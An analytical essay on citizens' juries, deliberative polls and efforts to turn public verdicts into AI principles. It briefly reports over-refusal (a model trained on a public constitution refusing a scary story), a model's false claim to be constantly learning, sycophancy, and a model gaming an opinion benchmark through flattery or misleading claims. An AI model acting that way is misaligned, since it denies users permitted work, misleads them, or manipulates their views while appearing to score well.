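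These changes vanished when people decided alone again. Members may therefore accept a group decision as a compromise without lastingly changing their minds. Sharing money with refugees differs from judging a policy on patient records, and jurors have far longer to form an opinion. But the experiment is a good reason to ask jurors for their private views after they have agreed on a report, and perhaps again some weeks later.

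Private ballots let a juror disagree without the others knowing, so they should reduce conformity that comes from embarrassment, but they can't undo persuasion that has already happened. The Yale students voted secretly and still followed their moderators, and the participants in the debt discussions completed their questionnaires privately. If a facilitator announces the totals of an early private ballot, jurors also learn which side is winning.

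Luskin and colleagues argue that deliberative polls avoid distortion partly because they discourage shows of hands and don't ask for a joint decision. If so, juries that seek consensus should have more trouble with conformity and domination. This is plausible, but all 21 events were deliberative polls, so the data can't be used to test it. One of the researchers, Fishkin, invented the method. A direct test would ask some groups to write a joint recommendation and others only to fill in a private questionnaire, after the same evidence and discussion.

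### Handing the job to software

Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, propose that language models take over parts of facilitation by prompting people to reflect, summarising thousands of comments and keeping discussions civil, while people continue to make the decisions. Their main argument is that this would cost less, since adding another participant to an online discussion requires only a little more computing, whereas adding another group to a jury project requires another trained person.

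They acknowledge that summaries by language models often under-represent minority views. They also warn that sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, can reinforce extreme opinions. Their argument is about design, and they do not measure how far such a facilitator would shift a group's opinions. Like an unbalanced list of reasons in an ordinary jury, a summary that leaves out a minority's objection could plausibly remove it from consideration before anyone votes.

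Using one model everywhere would also make its faults harder to average out. Suppose human facilitators unintentionally shift support for a proposal, typically by five percentage points, some up and some down. Across 25 groups with different facilitators, these shifts largely cancel, leaving a typical error of 5/√25, or one point. If a single model runs every group and shifts support by five points in the same direction each time, the error stays at five points however many groups take part. But software is much easier to test than a person. Organisers could randomly assign different models or instructions to groups and compare their private votes, and they could publish the exact instructions each facilitator followed.

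## What deliberative polls show with larger samples and control groups

Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab uses software to moderate its online deliberative polls. The software manages the speaking queue, prompts quiet people and moves each group through the agenda, so hundreds of people can talk in small groups at once. Participants answer the same questions before and after the discussions, as does a control group that doesn't take part. These polls can measure a change of opinion far more precisely than a jury can, but all participants read the same briefing, hear the same experts and respond to the same proposals.

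### America in One Room

In September 2019, 523 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend at a Dallas hotel for America in One Room, an event where they discussed the economy, immigration, the environment, health care and foreign policy. An advisory committee whose members held different views checked the briefing for balance. Participants stayed in the same groups of about 13 throughout, which implies about 40 groups. They rated 47 proposals from 0 to 10 before they came and again before they left. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, compared them with 844 voters who stayed at home and answered almost the same questionnaire.

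Deliberative polls estimate the effect of taking part by subtracting the control group's change in opinion from the participants' change. If support for a proposal falls by 12 points among participants and by 2 points in the control group, taking part accounts for 10 points of the fall. The subtraction removes the effects of that week's news and of answering the same questions twice.

A control group also helps because people who give extreme answers in one survey tend to give milder ones in the next, even if nothing has happened in between, since some of the extreme answers were flukes. Fishkin and colleagues concentrated on 26 proposals on which many Democrats and Republicans had started at opposite ends of the scale. After the weekend, the two parties' averages were significantly closer on 20 of them. If flukes explained much of that change, the control group's opinions should have shifted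 in a similar way, but they hardly moved.

Some of the shifts were large. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 66% to 34%, and Democratic support for a $15 minimum wage fell from 83% to 59%, according to PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022). Averages over many proposals are smaller. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses this event and three later American polls as a standard for judging how AI models influence people. It found that the gap between the parties shrank by an average of 0.31 points on the ten-point scale across the four polls.

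Fishkin and colleagues tracked opinion over time by averaging each person's answers to the 26 proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative).

| Issue | Before | After the weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
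| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

*Participants' average scores.*

The standard error of the immigration shift is 0.076, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.0 to 1.3 points if participants are treated as independent. With groups of 13 and an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the interval would be about 50% wider but would still be well above zero, so opinion clearly moved. The half-point shift on the economy could easily have gone undetected in a jury of 18.

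The participants moved to the left on four issues and to the right on the economy. The direction of the overall score therefore depended on which proposals the organisers had included. If the organisers had asked only about the economy, the same weekend would have seemed to make participants more conservative.

### How much of the change lasted

By July 2020, ten months after the event, most of the change in opinion had disappeared. Less than a third of the shift on immigration remained. Nearly all of the shift on health care remained, but it was small to begin with. Once Fishkin and colleagues allowed for changes in the control group, the long-term effect on policy opinions seemed to disappear.

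The weekend had a more lasting effect on political engagement. A year later, the participants differed significantly from the control group in how they intended to vote and how they actually voted. PolicyEd adds that people who had taken little interest in politics were more likely to vote and to think their views were worth hearing.

Fishkin and colleagues argue that the reversal does not reduce a poll's value as advice. The poll records what people think when the arguments are fresh, and afterwards they forget, return to their usual news sources and, in this case, live through a bitter election campaign. This defence is fair if people returned to their old views because they had forgotten what they learned, but weaker if other participants' views had swayed them and the effect wore off at home. Framing effects can fade too, as they did within ten days in Druckman and Nelson's experiment,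 so we can't tell from the fading of a change whether evidence or presentation caused it.

A government can act on a deliberative poll within weeks, before opinions revert, but a rule for a widely used AI system may apply for years to people who never took part in the poll. Stanford hopes its polls on AI will provide "durable steers". So far the Meta forums have compared opinions just before and just after the event, which can't show whether the changes last.

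### The polls on AI

Most of the large deliberative polls on AI come from a partnership between Stanford and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram.

| Date | Subject | Participants | Organisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Chatbots | 1,545 in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US | Meta, Stanford and the Behavioural Insights Team |
| October 2024 | AI agents | Nearly 900 in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey | Meta and Stanford |
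| October 2025 | Proposals in a Colorado law on AI | 202 across the US and 52 in Colorado | Stanford |
| November 2025 | AI agents | 503 in the US and India | Stanford and six companies |
| November 2025 | AI glasses | 319 in the US and 261 in India | Meta and Stanford |

The control groups were often as large as the groups that deliberated. The 2023 forum had 1,108 controls and the 2024 forum had 1,033, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025). The October 2025 poll had 273 controls nationally and 67 in Colorado.

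These polls took their questions from different sources. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* says the Colorado poll's proposals came from the law itself, which covers algorithms that make decisions about people in areas such as jobs, health care and housing. In the other polls, the agenda followed design choices that companies were facing. Meta chose the four countries for the 2023 forum, and the Behavioural Insights Team, a British consultancy, says it designed and ran the event. An advisory committee vetted the briefing and supplied many of the experts.

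Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft were behind the 2025 poll on agents. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* lists the Collective Intelligence Project, the Center for Democracy and Technology and academics from two Indian institutions among those who reviewed the briefing, and some of the reviewers also served as experts. Such review protects against factual errors and one-sided arguments, but it is less likely to change the topic, because reviewers mostly comment on the material they receive. For example, the glasses forum asked whether the glasses should record automatically, ask permission first or wait for the wearer's instruction. All three proposals concern the wearer's control. A bystander who doesn't want to be filmed at all would see little difference between the last two, although participants raised bystanders' privacy themselves.

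Participants in the poll on agents supported using them for low-risk tasks but were wary of using them for medical and financial ones. They became more open to risky uses if the user had to approve the final action, as Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) also reports. They preferred agents to ask about a user's cultural norms rather than guess from language or location. Stanford planned another industry-wide forum for 2026 with more companies.

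### The same proposal in different countries

The four countries in the 2023 forum held separate events on the same 38 proposals. Support for humanlike chatbots rose from 38% to 54% in Spain, by four points in the US and by one point in Brazil, but fell from 42% to 40% in Germany, according to Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*.

Chang and colleagues describe the Spanish result as 16% of participants changing their minds. But the share who answered "don't know" fell by six points and opposition fell by only eight, so some of the new supporters probably had no opinion before. This happens throughout the polls on AI, because people have fewer settled views on chatbots than on immigration. People who form their first opinion during an event may depend more on its briefing than those who arrive with an opinion and test it.

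The briefing was apparently the same in Spain and Germany, so it can't simply have pushed everyone towards humanlike chatbots. It could still have had a slant that appealed to one audience and annoyed another, as the wordings in the civil unions experiment seemed to do.

The two countries in the glasses forum differed mainly in how far they trusted other people to decide. After discussion, 74% of Indian participants and 39% of Americans wanted governments to decide how people use the glasses in public. Support had risen in both countries, slightly more in India. Support for letting workplaces and schools set their own rules ended almost level, rising from 75% to 80% in India and from 63% to 80% in the US. The US increase was the largest there for any proposal on who should decide. Support for glasses that record whenever they choose fell from 53% to 39% in India and from 18% to 16% in the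 US.

Comparisons across years are rougher. In 2023, the share of American participants who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives rose from 50% before the discussion to 54% after it. In 2025, it rose from 38% to 47%, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026), so the 2025 participants finished less positive than the 2023 participants had started. This doesn't necessarily mean the public had become less positive about AI, because the later forum had different participants and dealt with glasses instead of chatbots. But the starting point mattered at least as much as the discussion, so a result from 2023 is a poor guide to what a similar event would conclude now.

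### How much a few words matter

The lists of proposals contain several near-repeats, which allow a rough check on wording.

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots should use data such as online activity to personalise conversations | 65% | 32% | 59% | 43% |
| The same, with the user's permission | 83% | 58% | 80% | 71% |
| Chatbots should be humanlike | 48% | 40% | 54% | 43% |
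| As humanlike as possible, even if the user is not informed | 24% | 15% | 19% | 19% |
| As humanlike as possible, if the user is informed | 63% | 58% | 62% | 52% |
| Informed users may use chatbots in any way they like, including romantic relationships | 38% | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| Users may interact with chatbots in any legal way, informed or not | 64% | 47% | 48% | 42% |

*Support after discussion in the 2023 forum.*

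Adding the user's permission raised support for using online activity by 18 to 27 points. The weekend of discussion changed support for either version by no more than eight points in any country. Permission is a real safeguard, so people were right to respond to it. But if a company had listed only the version without permission, it would have found a majority against the practice in Germany and no majority for it in the US, and comparing the results with the control group would not have corrected that impression.

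The last two rows are closer to emphasis framing. Romantic conversation with a chatbot is legal, so people who accept every legal use, whether or not users are informed, should also accept romance for informed users. Yet the statement that mentioned romance was less popular in all four countries. Before discussion, it trailed by 28 points in Brazil, 24 in Germany, 20 in Spain and 9 in the US. Afterwards, the gaps were 26, 10, 10 and 5 points. Discussion may have weakened the effect of mentioning romance without removing it.

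Factors other than framing may have affected the answers. The romance statement leaves out "within legal bounds", so some people may have rejected it because they thought it allowed illegal uses. The same people also answered both statements, and answering them a second time may have made their answers more consistent.

Responses to a third statement make the inconsistency harder to explain away. In Brazil, 78% of participants wanted companies to train chatbots to offer friendly companionship only, and 64% wanted users to be free to interact in any legal way. At least 42% must have supported both. They may have meant that users can try anything and the chatbot can decline. But a company could cite the 78% to justify a strict limit or the 64% to justify having no limit.

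Participants in the glasses forum rated the same proposals twice, once for the present and once for a future, ten years away, in which many people wear AI glasses. In the US, support after discussion was 16% in both cases for glasses that start recording on their own, 46% and 41% for glasses that ask first, and 86% and 83% for glasses that the wearer controls. In India, support for each proposal differed by no more than three points between the two cases (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026, tables for India).

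These opinions probably are stable, but the test was easy to pass. Everybody saw both versions, which encourages people to repeat their answers, and the proposals stayed the same. A harder test would have shown half the participants a scenario about a blind person who uses the glasses to read street signs, and the other half one about a stranger filming children in a park.

### Who turns up

America in One Room drew both groups from a panel that NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, recruits by random sampling. The 2023 forum on chatbots used YouGov, a polling company whose panel members sign themselves up.

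YouGov interviewed 16,344 people across the four countries, and 5,476 said they were interested in taking part. It assigned 3,974 of them to the event and 1,502 to the control group. Of those invited to the event, 1,545 (39%) took part, or 9% of everyone interviewed. In the control group, 74% completed the final survey.

Choosing controls who had also volunteered was sensible, because it avoids comparing keen people with indifferent ones. However, three fifths of the people invited to the event dropped out, against a quarter of the controls. Those who attended the weekend event may have been more curious about AI, or more willing to change their minds. The control group therefore can't fully prove that the event caused the changes, although Chang and colleagues treat it as proof. Surveying everyone invited to the event, including those who stayed away, would have given a fairer comparison.

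At the start of the American glasses forum, participants and controls differed significantly on only two proposals, both about letting the AI assistant decide how people use the glasses. The groups therefore began with similar opinions, but the controls might still have reacted differently if they had attended.

YouGov weighted the 2023 results to match each population on age, gender and education, and also on race in the US, but not on experience with AI. About 60% of participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, less than a year after ChatGPT came out. In the US, users were about 20 points more favourable to humanlike chatbots than non-users were. If only 30% of the American public had used one, correcting for this would cut initial support by about six points, from 39% to 33%, which is more than the four points gained during the event. The 30% is only an illustration, but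 it shows that self-selection can affect a poll's results by more than the change being measured.

The Indian glasses sample was more visibly skewed. Only 18% of its members lived in rural areas, where most Indians live, and 45% were graduates. Part of the difference between India and the US may therefore come from comparing educated city dwellers with a broader American sample.

Jury organisers deal with self-selection differently. The Manchester juries on patient records recruited through a job website, a narrower source than a national panel, but they set quotas for opinion, which YouGov's weights did not cover. In *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies*, Spada and Peixoto (2025) count low acceptance rates among the main obstacles to claiming that a mini-public represents the population, and argue that quotas don't remove them.

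None of these projects asked the same questions of people recruited in both ways, so the size of the recruitment method's effect on verdicts is unknown. It is probably small for proposals that nearly everyone supports, such as letting wearers control their own glasses, and larger where people who know the technology disagree with people who don't.

### What a precise estimate leaves out

Spada and Peixoto distinguish between how well participants match the public when they arrive and how well their final opinions match what the public would think after a similar process. To judge the second, they suggest treating a mini-public as a single treated group in a larger trial. A deliberative poll has many small groups, so the effect of a persuasive talker at one table can average out. But it has only one briefing, one set of experts and one list of proposals, and the effects of these don't average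 out however many people take part.

The variance of a poll's result makes this clear:

τ² + γ²/k + ω²/n

Here τ is the typical effect of choosing one reasonable briefing, set of experts and list of proposals over another. γ is the typical difference between small groups, and ω is the typical difference between people within a group. k is the number of groups, and n is the number of people.

This example assumes a poll the size of America in One Room, with 520 people in 40 groups and opinion split almost evenly. It also assumes that groups typically differ by ten percentage points and that the choice of materials typically shifts support by five. People within groups then differ by about 49 points. The groups contribute an error of 10/√40, or 1.6 points, and individuals contribute 49/√520, or 2.1. Combined as the square root of the sum of their squares, these give 2.7 points, which is the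 most error that could be estimated from the poll's own data. Including the five points for the materials in the same way raises the total error to 5.7. Doubling the number of people and groups would reduce it only to 5.3.

Nobody knows the real value of τ, because these polls did not vary their materials. The control group never saw the briefing, so subtracting its change isolates the effect of the whole event but doesn't separate the effects of the evidence, the experts, the discussion and the way the organisers described the problem. The event also included moderating software, and 20% of American participants in the glasses forum agreed that it sometimes tried to influence their group.

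Spada and Peixoto propose combining several independent mini-publics, but acknowledge that this would be expensive and technically difficult. If each mini-public had its own briefing and experts, the differences between their results would show how large τ is, and averaging those results would reduce the error.

A single large poll could also test framing without recruiting anyone extra. The organisers could randomly give 20 of the 40 groups a briefing that opened with the benefits of a technology, and give the other 20 the same facts with the risks first. With 13 people in each group and an intraclass correlation of 0.1, about 16 groups per briefing would be enough to detect a shift from 40% to 60%. Each half would need its own sessions with the experts, because questions from one half could expose the other to its framing.

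Testing the wording of the final proposals would be even easier. If the organisers split every group between two versions of the questionnaire, a poll of 520 people could detect a difference of about 12 percentage points. Juries could also split their members this way.

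## Using citizens' verdicts to specify the values of AI systems

A company that wants its AI system to reflect public opinion has to turn votes and recommendations into something a model can learn from. The organisers have to choose a question, collect statements or votes, combine them, write principles, train or instruct the model, and test the result. They can influence the outcome at every step, and most steps come after the public's part is over.

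### From a thousand people to 75 principles

In 2023 Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked 1,002 American adults what rules a chatbot should follow and trained a model on the answers. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, believe it was the first language model trained on principles collected from the public. They used Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, in which a model compares two draft replies, picks the one that better fits a principle from a written list, called a constitution, and learns from many such choices.

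The researchers asked participants, "What rules should our AI follow?" People can answer that without thinking about a particular case or a rule's drawbacks, whereas the 2019 jurors had to say how much accuracy they would give up. The sample matched the population on age, gender, income and region. But the researchers screened out people who hadn't read about or discussed generative AI, because earlier trials without this filter had produced too many nonsense answers. Only 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT that March, so the filter may have excluded a large minority. Participants had no briefing from witnesses and no group discussion. They read instructions, then used Polis, a website where people agree, disagree or pass on short statements and add their own.

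The researchers started the list with 21 statements to show what a usable rule looked like, seven of them inspired by the constitution Anthropic already used. Huang and colleagues think these starter statements are unlikely to have made much difference, since the list grew to 275. The published lists partly support this. Nine of the 21 reappear almost word for word among the 75 final principles, which gives them no obvious advantage, since slightly under half of all statements qualified. However, five of those nine came from Anthropic's constitution. The researchers later found that the public's constitution and Anthropic's shared about half of their ideas, so some of that agreement was with Anthropic's own suggestions. The starters also showed participants what sort of rule to propose, and none of them was about who should be allowed to use the chatbot or which jobs should stay with people.

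Participants submitted 1,127 statements, and moderators cut the list to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and anything they considered irrelevant. They dropped "The AI should report illegal activity" because a chatbot couldn't do that. An AI agent with access to email could do it today, and people might disagree strongly about whether it should.

The researchers then ranked the statements by "group-aware consensus". An algorithm had sorted participants into two groups by their votes, one nearly twice as large as the other. A statement's score is the share of the first group that agrees multiplied by the share of the second group that agrees. If 86% of each group agrees, the score is 0.74, above the eventual cut-off of 0.723. If 95% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller one agree, overall support is still 86%, but the score is 0.67, below the cut-off.

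*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process involves a kind of majority rule, but that is too simple, because a statement with 60% support in both groups would score only 0.36. The rule in effect gives each group a veto, but it doesn't protect a minority that the algorithm doesn't identify as a group. Revel and Pénigaud show that such methods can also favour weakly supported statements. If 80% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans approve of one statement, and 30% and 35% approve of another, the second counts as the better bridge between the parties, although fewer people approve of it overall.

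The researchers based the cut-off on Anthropic's constitution, which contained 95 separate ideas. They took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95 ideas, which made the two models easier to compare. They acknowledge that there was no single right length. The median statement scored 0.70, so many were close to the cut-off. Participants cast 38,252 votes, an average of at most about 140 per remaining statement. With that many votes, chance alone would typically move a score near the cut-off by about 0.05, enough to determine whether many of these statements were included.

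The cut-off also removed the main disagreements. It excluded both a starter statement that put the common good above individual rights and one that put individual liberty above collective welfare. None of the eight starters the researchers had tagged as potentially controversial survived with its original wording, although a principle on conspiracy theories comes close to one of them. The final constitution includes principles to encourage the common good and to respect human autonomy, but doesn't rank them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model.

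The researchers rewrote each statement to begin with words such as "Choose the response that", so "AI should be respectful" became an instruction to choose the most respectful response. This turns a minimum standard into something to maximise. One principle was to choose the response that is "least scary". When a user asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on the public constitution refused, while a model trained in the same way on Anthropic's constitution wrote one. The people who voted for that principle may have been thinking of threatening machines rather than scary fiction.

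The two models did about equally well in tests of knowledge and mathematics, and the public model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. People had asked for an impartial chatbot, and the public model's answers to political questions matched the opinions of every American political group slightly less well than the other model's did, by two or three percentage points. This was probably because it more often declined to give an opinion.

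None of these tests measured whether the model followed its principles, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how far a model trained in this way follows a given principle. One public principle favoured responses that indicate learning from mistakes. In a published example, a user asked whether the model could learn new things. The model trained on the public constitution replied that it was constantly learning and getting smarter, while the other model correctly denied that it could learn from new experiences. Huang and colleagues present the contrast as a sign that each model reflects its constitution, but the public constitution also demanded truthfulness, and its model's answer was false.

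### What laboratories have done since

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic later used one clause of the public constitution to train a model that it released.

OpenAI asked people to judge examples instead of proposing rules. Its public Model Spec describes how its models should behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people. *Collective alignment* (2025) later gives a fuller account, in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts. For each prompt, they ranked four possible responses and explained their choices. An AI model ranked the same responses by applying the Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy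 theories.

Examples test people's views better than slogans because they show what a rule would do. But OpenAI chose the prompts and generated the responses, and it acknowledges that this selection shaped the feedback. Participants also judged each example in isolation, so, as OpenAI notes, someone could prefer a response containing erotica without considering how the same policy would affect children.

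The 80% agreement figure is hard to interpret. If it refers to pairs of responses, random rankings would agree half the time. The model doing the ranking had also learned from earlier data on human preferences, which may have raised the figure regardless of what is in the Model Spec. OpenAI could check this by asking the same model to rank the responses without seeing the document. If agreement stayed close to 80%, the result would be weak evidence of whether the public supports the Model Spec.

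OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. A reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted amendments and tested whether they improved agreement with the participants. Separately, a researcher read the responses, drafted amendments by hand and noticed that participants would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. OpenAI's staff then adopted some proposals, postponed some and rejected others. They did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company continues to invest in this kind of public feedback.

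In January 2026 Anthropic announced that it would train Claude on an 84-page constitution meant to instil good judgement and ethical character (Sibarium, 2026, *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’*). Joe Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee who helped write it, discussed writing such documents in a talk at Yale Law School (*Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, 2026). A long document has more room than a list of one-line principles for a jury's reasons and the conditions on its recommendations, but it would also make it harder to tell which parts of the model's behaviour came from the jury.

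### One set of votes, two rules

The votes from the 2019 juries in Coventry and Manchester show how turning a verdict into a general rule can go wrong. The 36 jurors had to choose between more accurate AI systems and ones that could explain their decisions. In the two medical scenarios, 64 of the 72 votes went to the most accurate system, which gave no explanation. In the criminal justice scenario, 28 of the 36 jurors chose a less accurate system that gave a full or partial explanation. A developer who had only the medical votes might write a rule to prefer the most accurate system even if nobody can explain its decisions, and one who had only the criminal justice votes might write the opposite rule.

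Both rules are fair summaries of what the jurors decided, but they give opposite instructions.

| Decision | Jurors who voted against the accuracy rule | Jurors who voted against the explanation rule |
|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 5 | 31 |
| Kidney transplant | 3 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 27 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 28 | 8 |

*Out of 36 jurors.*

Combining all the votes doesn't solve the problem. The most accurate system received 81 of the 144 votes (56%), but this apparent majority for the accuracy rule exists because the organisers happened to choose two medical scenarios out of four. Without the stroke scenario, the system would have received 50 of 108 votes (46%).

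The consensus method from 2023 might not have helped either. As general statements, both rules would probably have divided people, so the cut-off would have removed both rules and hidden how much the jurors agreed about each case. Thirty-one of the 36 jurors agreed about strokes and 33 about kidneys, shares about as high as the 2023 cut-off required. Many apparent disagreements about values may likewise arise because people are imagining different situations.

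A rule that names its conditions can keep both results:

> Prefer the most accurate system when a mistake could seriously harm the person and an explanation would not help them. Prefer a system that can explain its decision when the person could use the reasons to challenge it or do better next time, or when people need to check it for bias. Before choosing, find out whether an explanation makes the system less accurate.

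This rule goes against 25 of the 144 votes in the four scenarios, compared with 63 for the accuracy rule and 81 for the explanation rule. It was written to match votes already cast, so it was bound to fit well and needs testing on new cases. Suppose a prison wants one AI system to identify prisoners who may attempt suicide tonight, and another to advise on which prisoners to release early. A rule for "criminal justice" would favour explanation in both cases. The conditional rule would favour accuracy for the suicide warning, because a mistake could be fatal and staff can check on the prisoner. It would favour explanation for early release, because a prisoner could challenge a wrong fact or learn what to change.

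These conditions come from the reasons the jurors gave, but the votes can't show which reasons decided the outcome. The votes would better support a much narrower rule covering only strokes, kidneys, job applicants and offenders, but that rule would be no use for the prison. A rule that covers more cases depends more on the judgement of the person who wrote it. Jurors could reduce this problem by voting on a few cases chosen to separate the conditions, such as a decision that is urgent but also open to bias.

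The conditional rule should also specify how large a gain in accuracy justifies giving up an explanation, since the jurors voted only on gains of 10 and 20 percentage points.

### Whether these are the public's values

Deliberation has an advantage over asking people for rules on a website, because jurors learn how a system works and what the drawbacks of each choice are before they vote. They also explain their reasons, and nobody could have written the conditional rule without them. A developer can work out what to do about a slower illness from the jurors' remarks about urgency, but not from the count of 31 votes for the most accurate system in the stroke scenario.

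Legitimacy is another argument for using citizens' verdicts. Enríquez and colleagues cite research showing that people more readily accept decisions they dislike if they think the process was fair and inclusive. An experiment by Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, suggests that hearing other people's reasons can help. All 181 participants were shown decisions about wage and hiring policies that went against their stated preferences. Those who had first explored a display of other people's predicted views, with recordings of them describing their own experiences, considered the decisions more legitimate and trusted the process more. The display did not consistently make them more willing to engage with people who disagreed.

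That result supports publishing jurors' reasons along with their votes. But people can consider a process legitimate without noticing that the organisers left out an important option. A company that cared only about acceptance could use moving personal stories to win support for a badly chosen question.

The weight the results deserve depends partly on what a collective opinion is. Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, want the most powerful AI systems to follow the "will of humanity". They define it as everyone's considered preferences about all possible futures, and picture it as an enormous table with a row for each person. They acknowledge that any decision also requires a method for combining the rows, but don't say which method is right.

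Revel and Pénigaud illustrate why this gap matters with an example in which seven people rank three options. Four prefer A, then B, then C; two prefer B, then C, then A; and one prefers C, then B, then A. If each person's first choice counts as one vote, A wins with four. If a first choice earns two points and a second choice earns one, B beats A by nine points to eight. The rankings are the same in both cases and both methods are reasonable, so even a complete record of what everyone wants would not settle what an AI system should do.

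Revel and Pénigaud also criticise fixed options, since most political problems don't come as multiple-choice questions. They propose that people write freely, with a language model prompting them to reflect and then summarising where they agree and disagree. In their comparison of methods, they rate the framing in this approach as "none", compared with "significant" for a deliberative poll. The rating of "none" seems too generous, because somebody still has to choose the topic, and the model's prompts and summaries can stress one consideration over another, as Revel and Pénigaud partly recognise when they discuss bias. Open answers move some of the framing from the questionnaire to the summary, where participants are less likely to see it.

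Revel and Pénigaud conclude that AI-assisted summaries of opinion should help people understand one another, not produce binding decisions. Applied to a model's values, this would mean that a developer has to respond to a jury's verdict as evidence, and that later juries can overturn it. The small size of juries also supports this approach, because eighteen people can find a good argument but can't show how many of a chatbot's users would accept it.

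### How much power to give the result

Ovadya and colleagues, including Revel, are more open to binding decisions if the process is good enough. Their Democracy Levels framework describes how much control an organisation has handed over. The right-hand column applies the framework to a rule on explanations.

| Level | What the public process does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The company writes the rule itself |
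| L1 | Informs the company | A jury makes recommendations, and the company decides what to do with them |
| L2 | Produces a complete decision | The jury's rule takes effect unless the company amends or vetoes it by a procedure set in advance |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision | The company must adopt the rule if it is feasible |
| L4 | Starts automatically | A binding process begins before every major release |
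| L5 | Governs the process itself | Public bodies also decide when and how such processes run |

Ovadya and colleagues place both Collective Constitutional AI and Meta's forums at L1. Collective Constitutional AI might have reached L2 if Anthropic had decided beforehand how to merge, reword and accept or reject the public's statements. It could have reached L3 if Anthropic had promised to adopt the result. OpenAI's 2025 exercise also fits L1, because the company's staff decided which proposals to accept.

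A higher level isn't always better. Ovadya and colleagues warn that a company could bind itself to a poor decision if the participants were badly informed or unrepresentative. They therefore assess the quality of the process separately, including whether participants had the important facts and whether the result is specific enough to use. Meta's Oversight Board is at L4 because it makes binding decisions about individual posts, but its designers did not intend it to represent the public.

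The level also doesn't show who controls the question. A company could promise to obey a jury and then ask it only whether a chatbot should be friendly or formal. Framing matters more at higher levels, because the company's staff can correct a result caused by a badly written charge at L1 but not at L3. L5 comes closest to solving this, since the public bodies control the process. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) instead proposes a citizens' assembly independent of both the leading laboratories and national governments. Independence would remove one obvious interest from the design, but somebody would still have to write the charge and choose the witnesses.

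Ovadya and colleagues see the strongest case for such a process where a decision has large effects on other people who can't easily avoid them. That makes the rule on explanations in criminal justice a much better subject for a jury than a chatbot's sense of humour, since an offender can't choose which system the police use, but a user who dislikes a chatbot's jokes can change a setting.

### Judging a model by its influence on users

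Developers can also use deliberative polls to test a model without turning the results into principles. DeliberationBench, by Hewitt and colleagues, tests whether talking to a chatbot changes people's opinions in the same direction as taking part in a deliberative poll. The researchers had 4,088 Americans talk to one of six leading models. Three quarters discussed one of 12 policy topics from earlier polls, and the rest, a control group, discussed travel. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average.

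Across 65 proposals, the shifts in opinion after these conversations tended to resemble those in the polls. The association was statistically significant for proposals on American politics (p = 0.02) and on chatbots (p = 0.01). People who had talked about travel showed no sign of it. The six models had very similar effects, although participants found some much more enjoyable than others.

Unlike the polls, the chatbots did not bring people's opinions closer together. After the conversations, the spread of opinion grew slightly, though not clearly more than in the control group (p = 0.07), and the gap between Democrats and Republicans hardly changed. Hewitt and colleagues suggest the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but didn't test this.

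This approach is attractive because people who disagree about a policy can still agree on what counts as a fair way to change someone's mind. But the benchmark depends on how the polls behind it were framed. If a poll's briefing and a model both stressed the benefits of humanlike chatbots and neglected the risks, the model would still score well. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that organisers can't choose briefing material from a neutral standpoint. They left out topics such as immigration because the facts had changed since the polls, and they expect to need new polls on AI soon.

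They advise developers not to use the benchmark as a training target. A model could learn to shift opinions in the expected direction through flattery or misleading claims, and this would not show in the score. A low score isn't necessarily bad, since a model might correct an error in the original briefing. The benchmark is most useful for flagging conversations for researchers to read, especially if a model moves opinion in a direction that benefits its developer.

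### Reducing the organisers' influence

Measuring the effect of a charge precisely would take about 15 juries for each wording, but a developer could use far fewer to screen out unreliable principles. One design uses four juries, one for each combination of two charges and two teams of witnesses. The developer adopts a principle only if it wins a majority in all four juries.

| Support among the informed public | Passes one jury | Passes all four |
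|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 3% |
| 60% | 74% | 30% |
| 70% | 94% | 78% |
| 80% | Over 99% | 98% |

*Juries of 18, with at least ten votes needed. The figures assume that jurors decide independently and that the charge and witnesses make no difference.*

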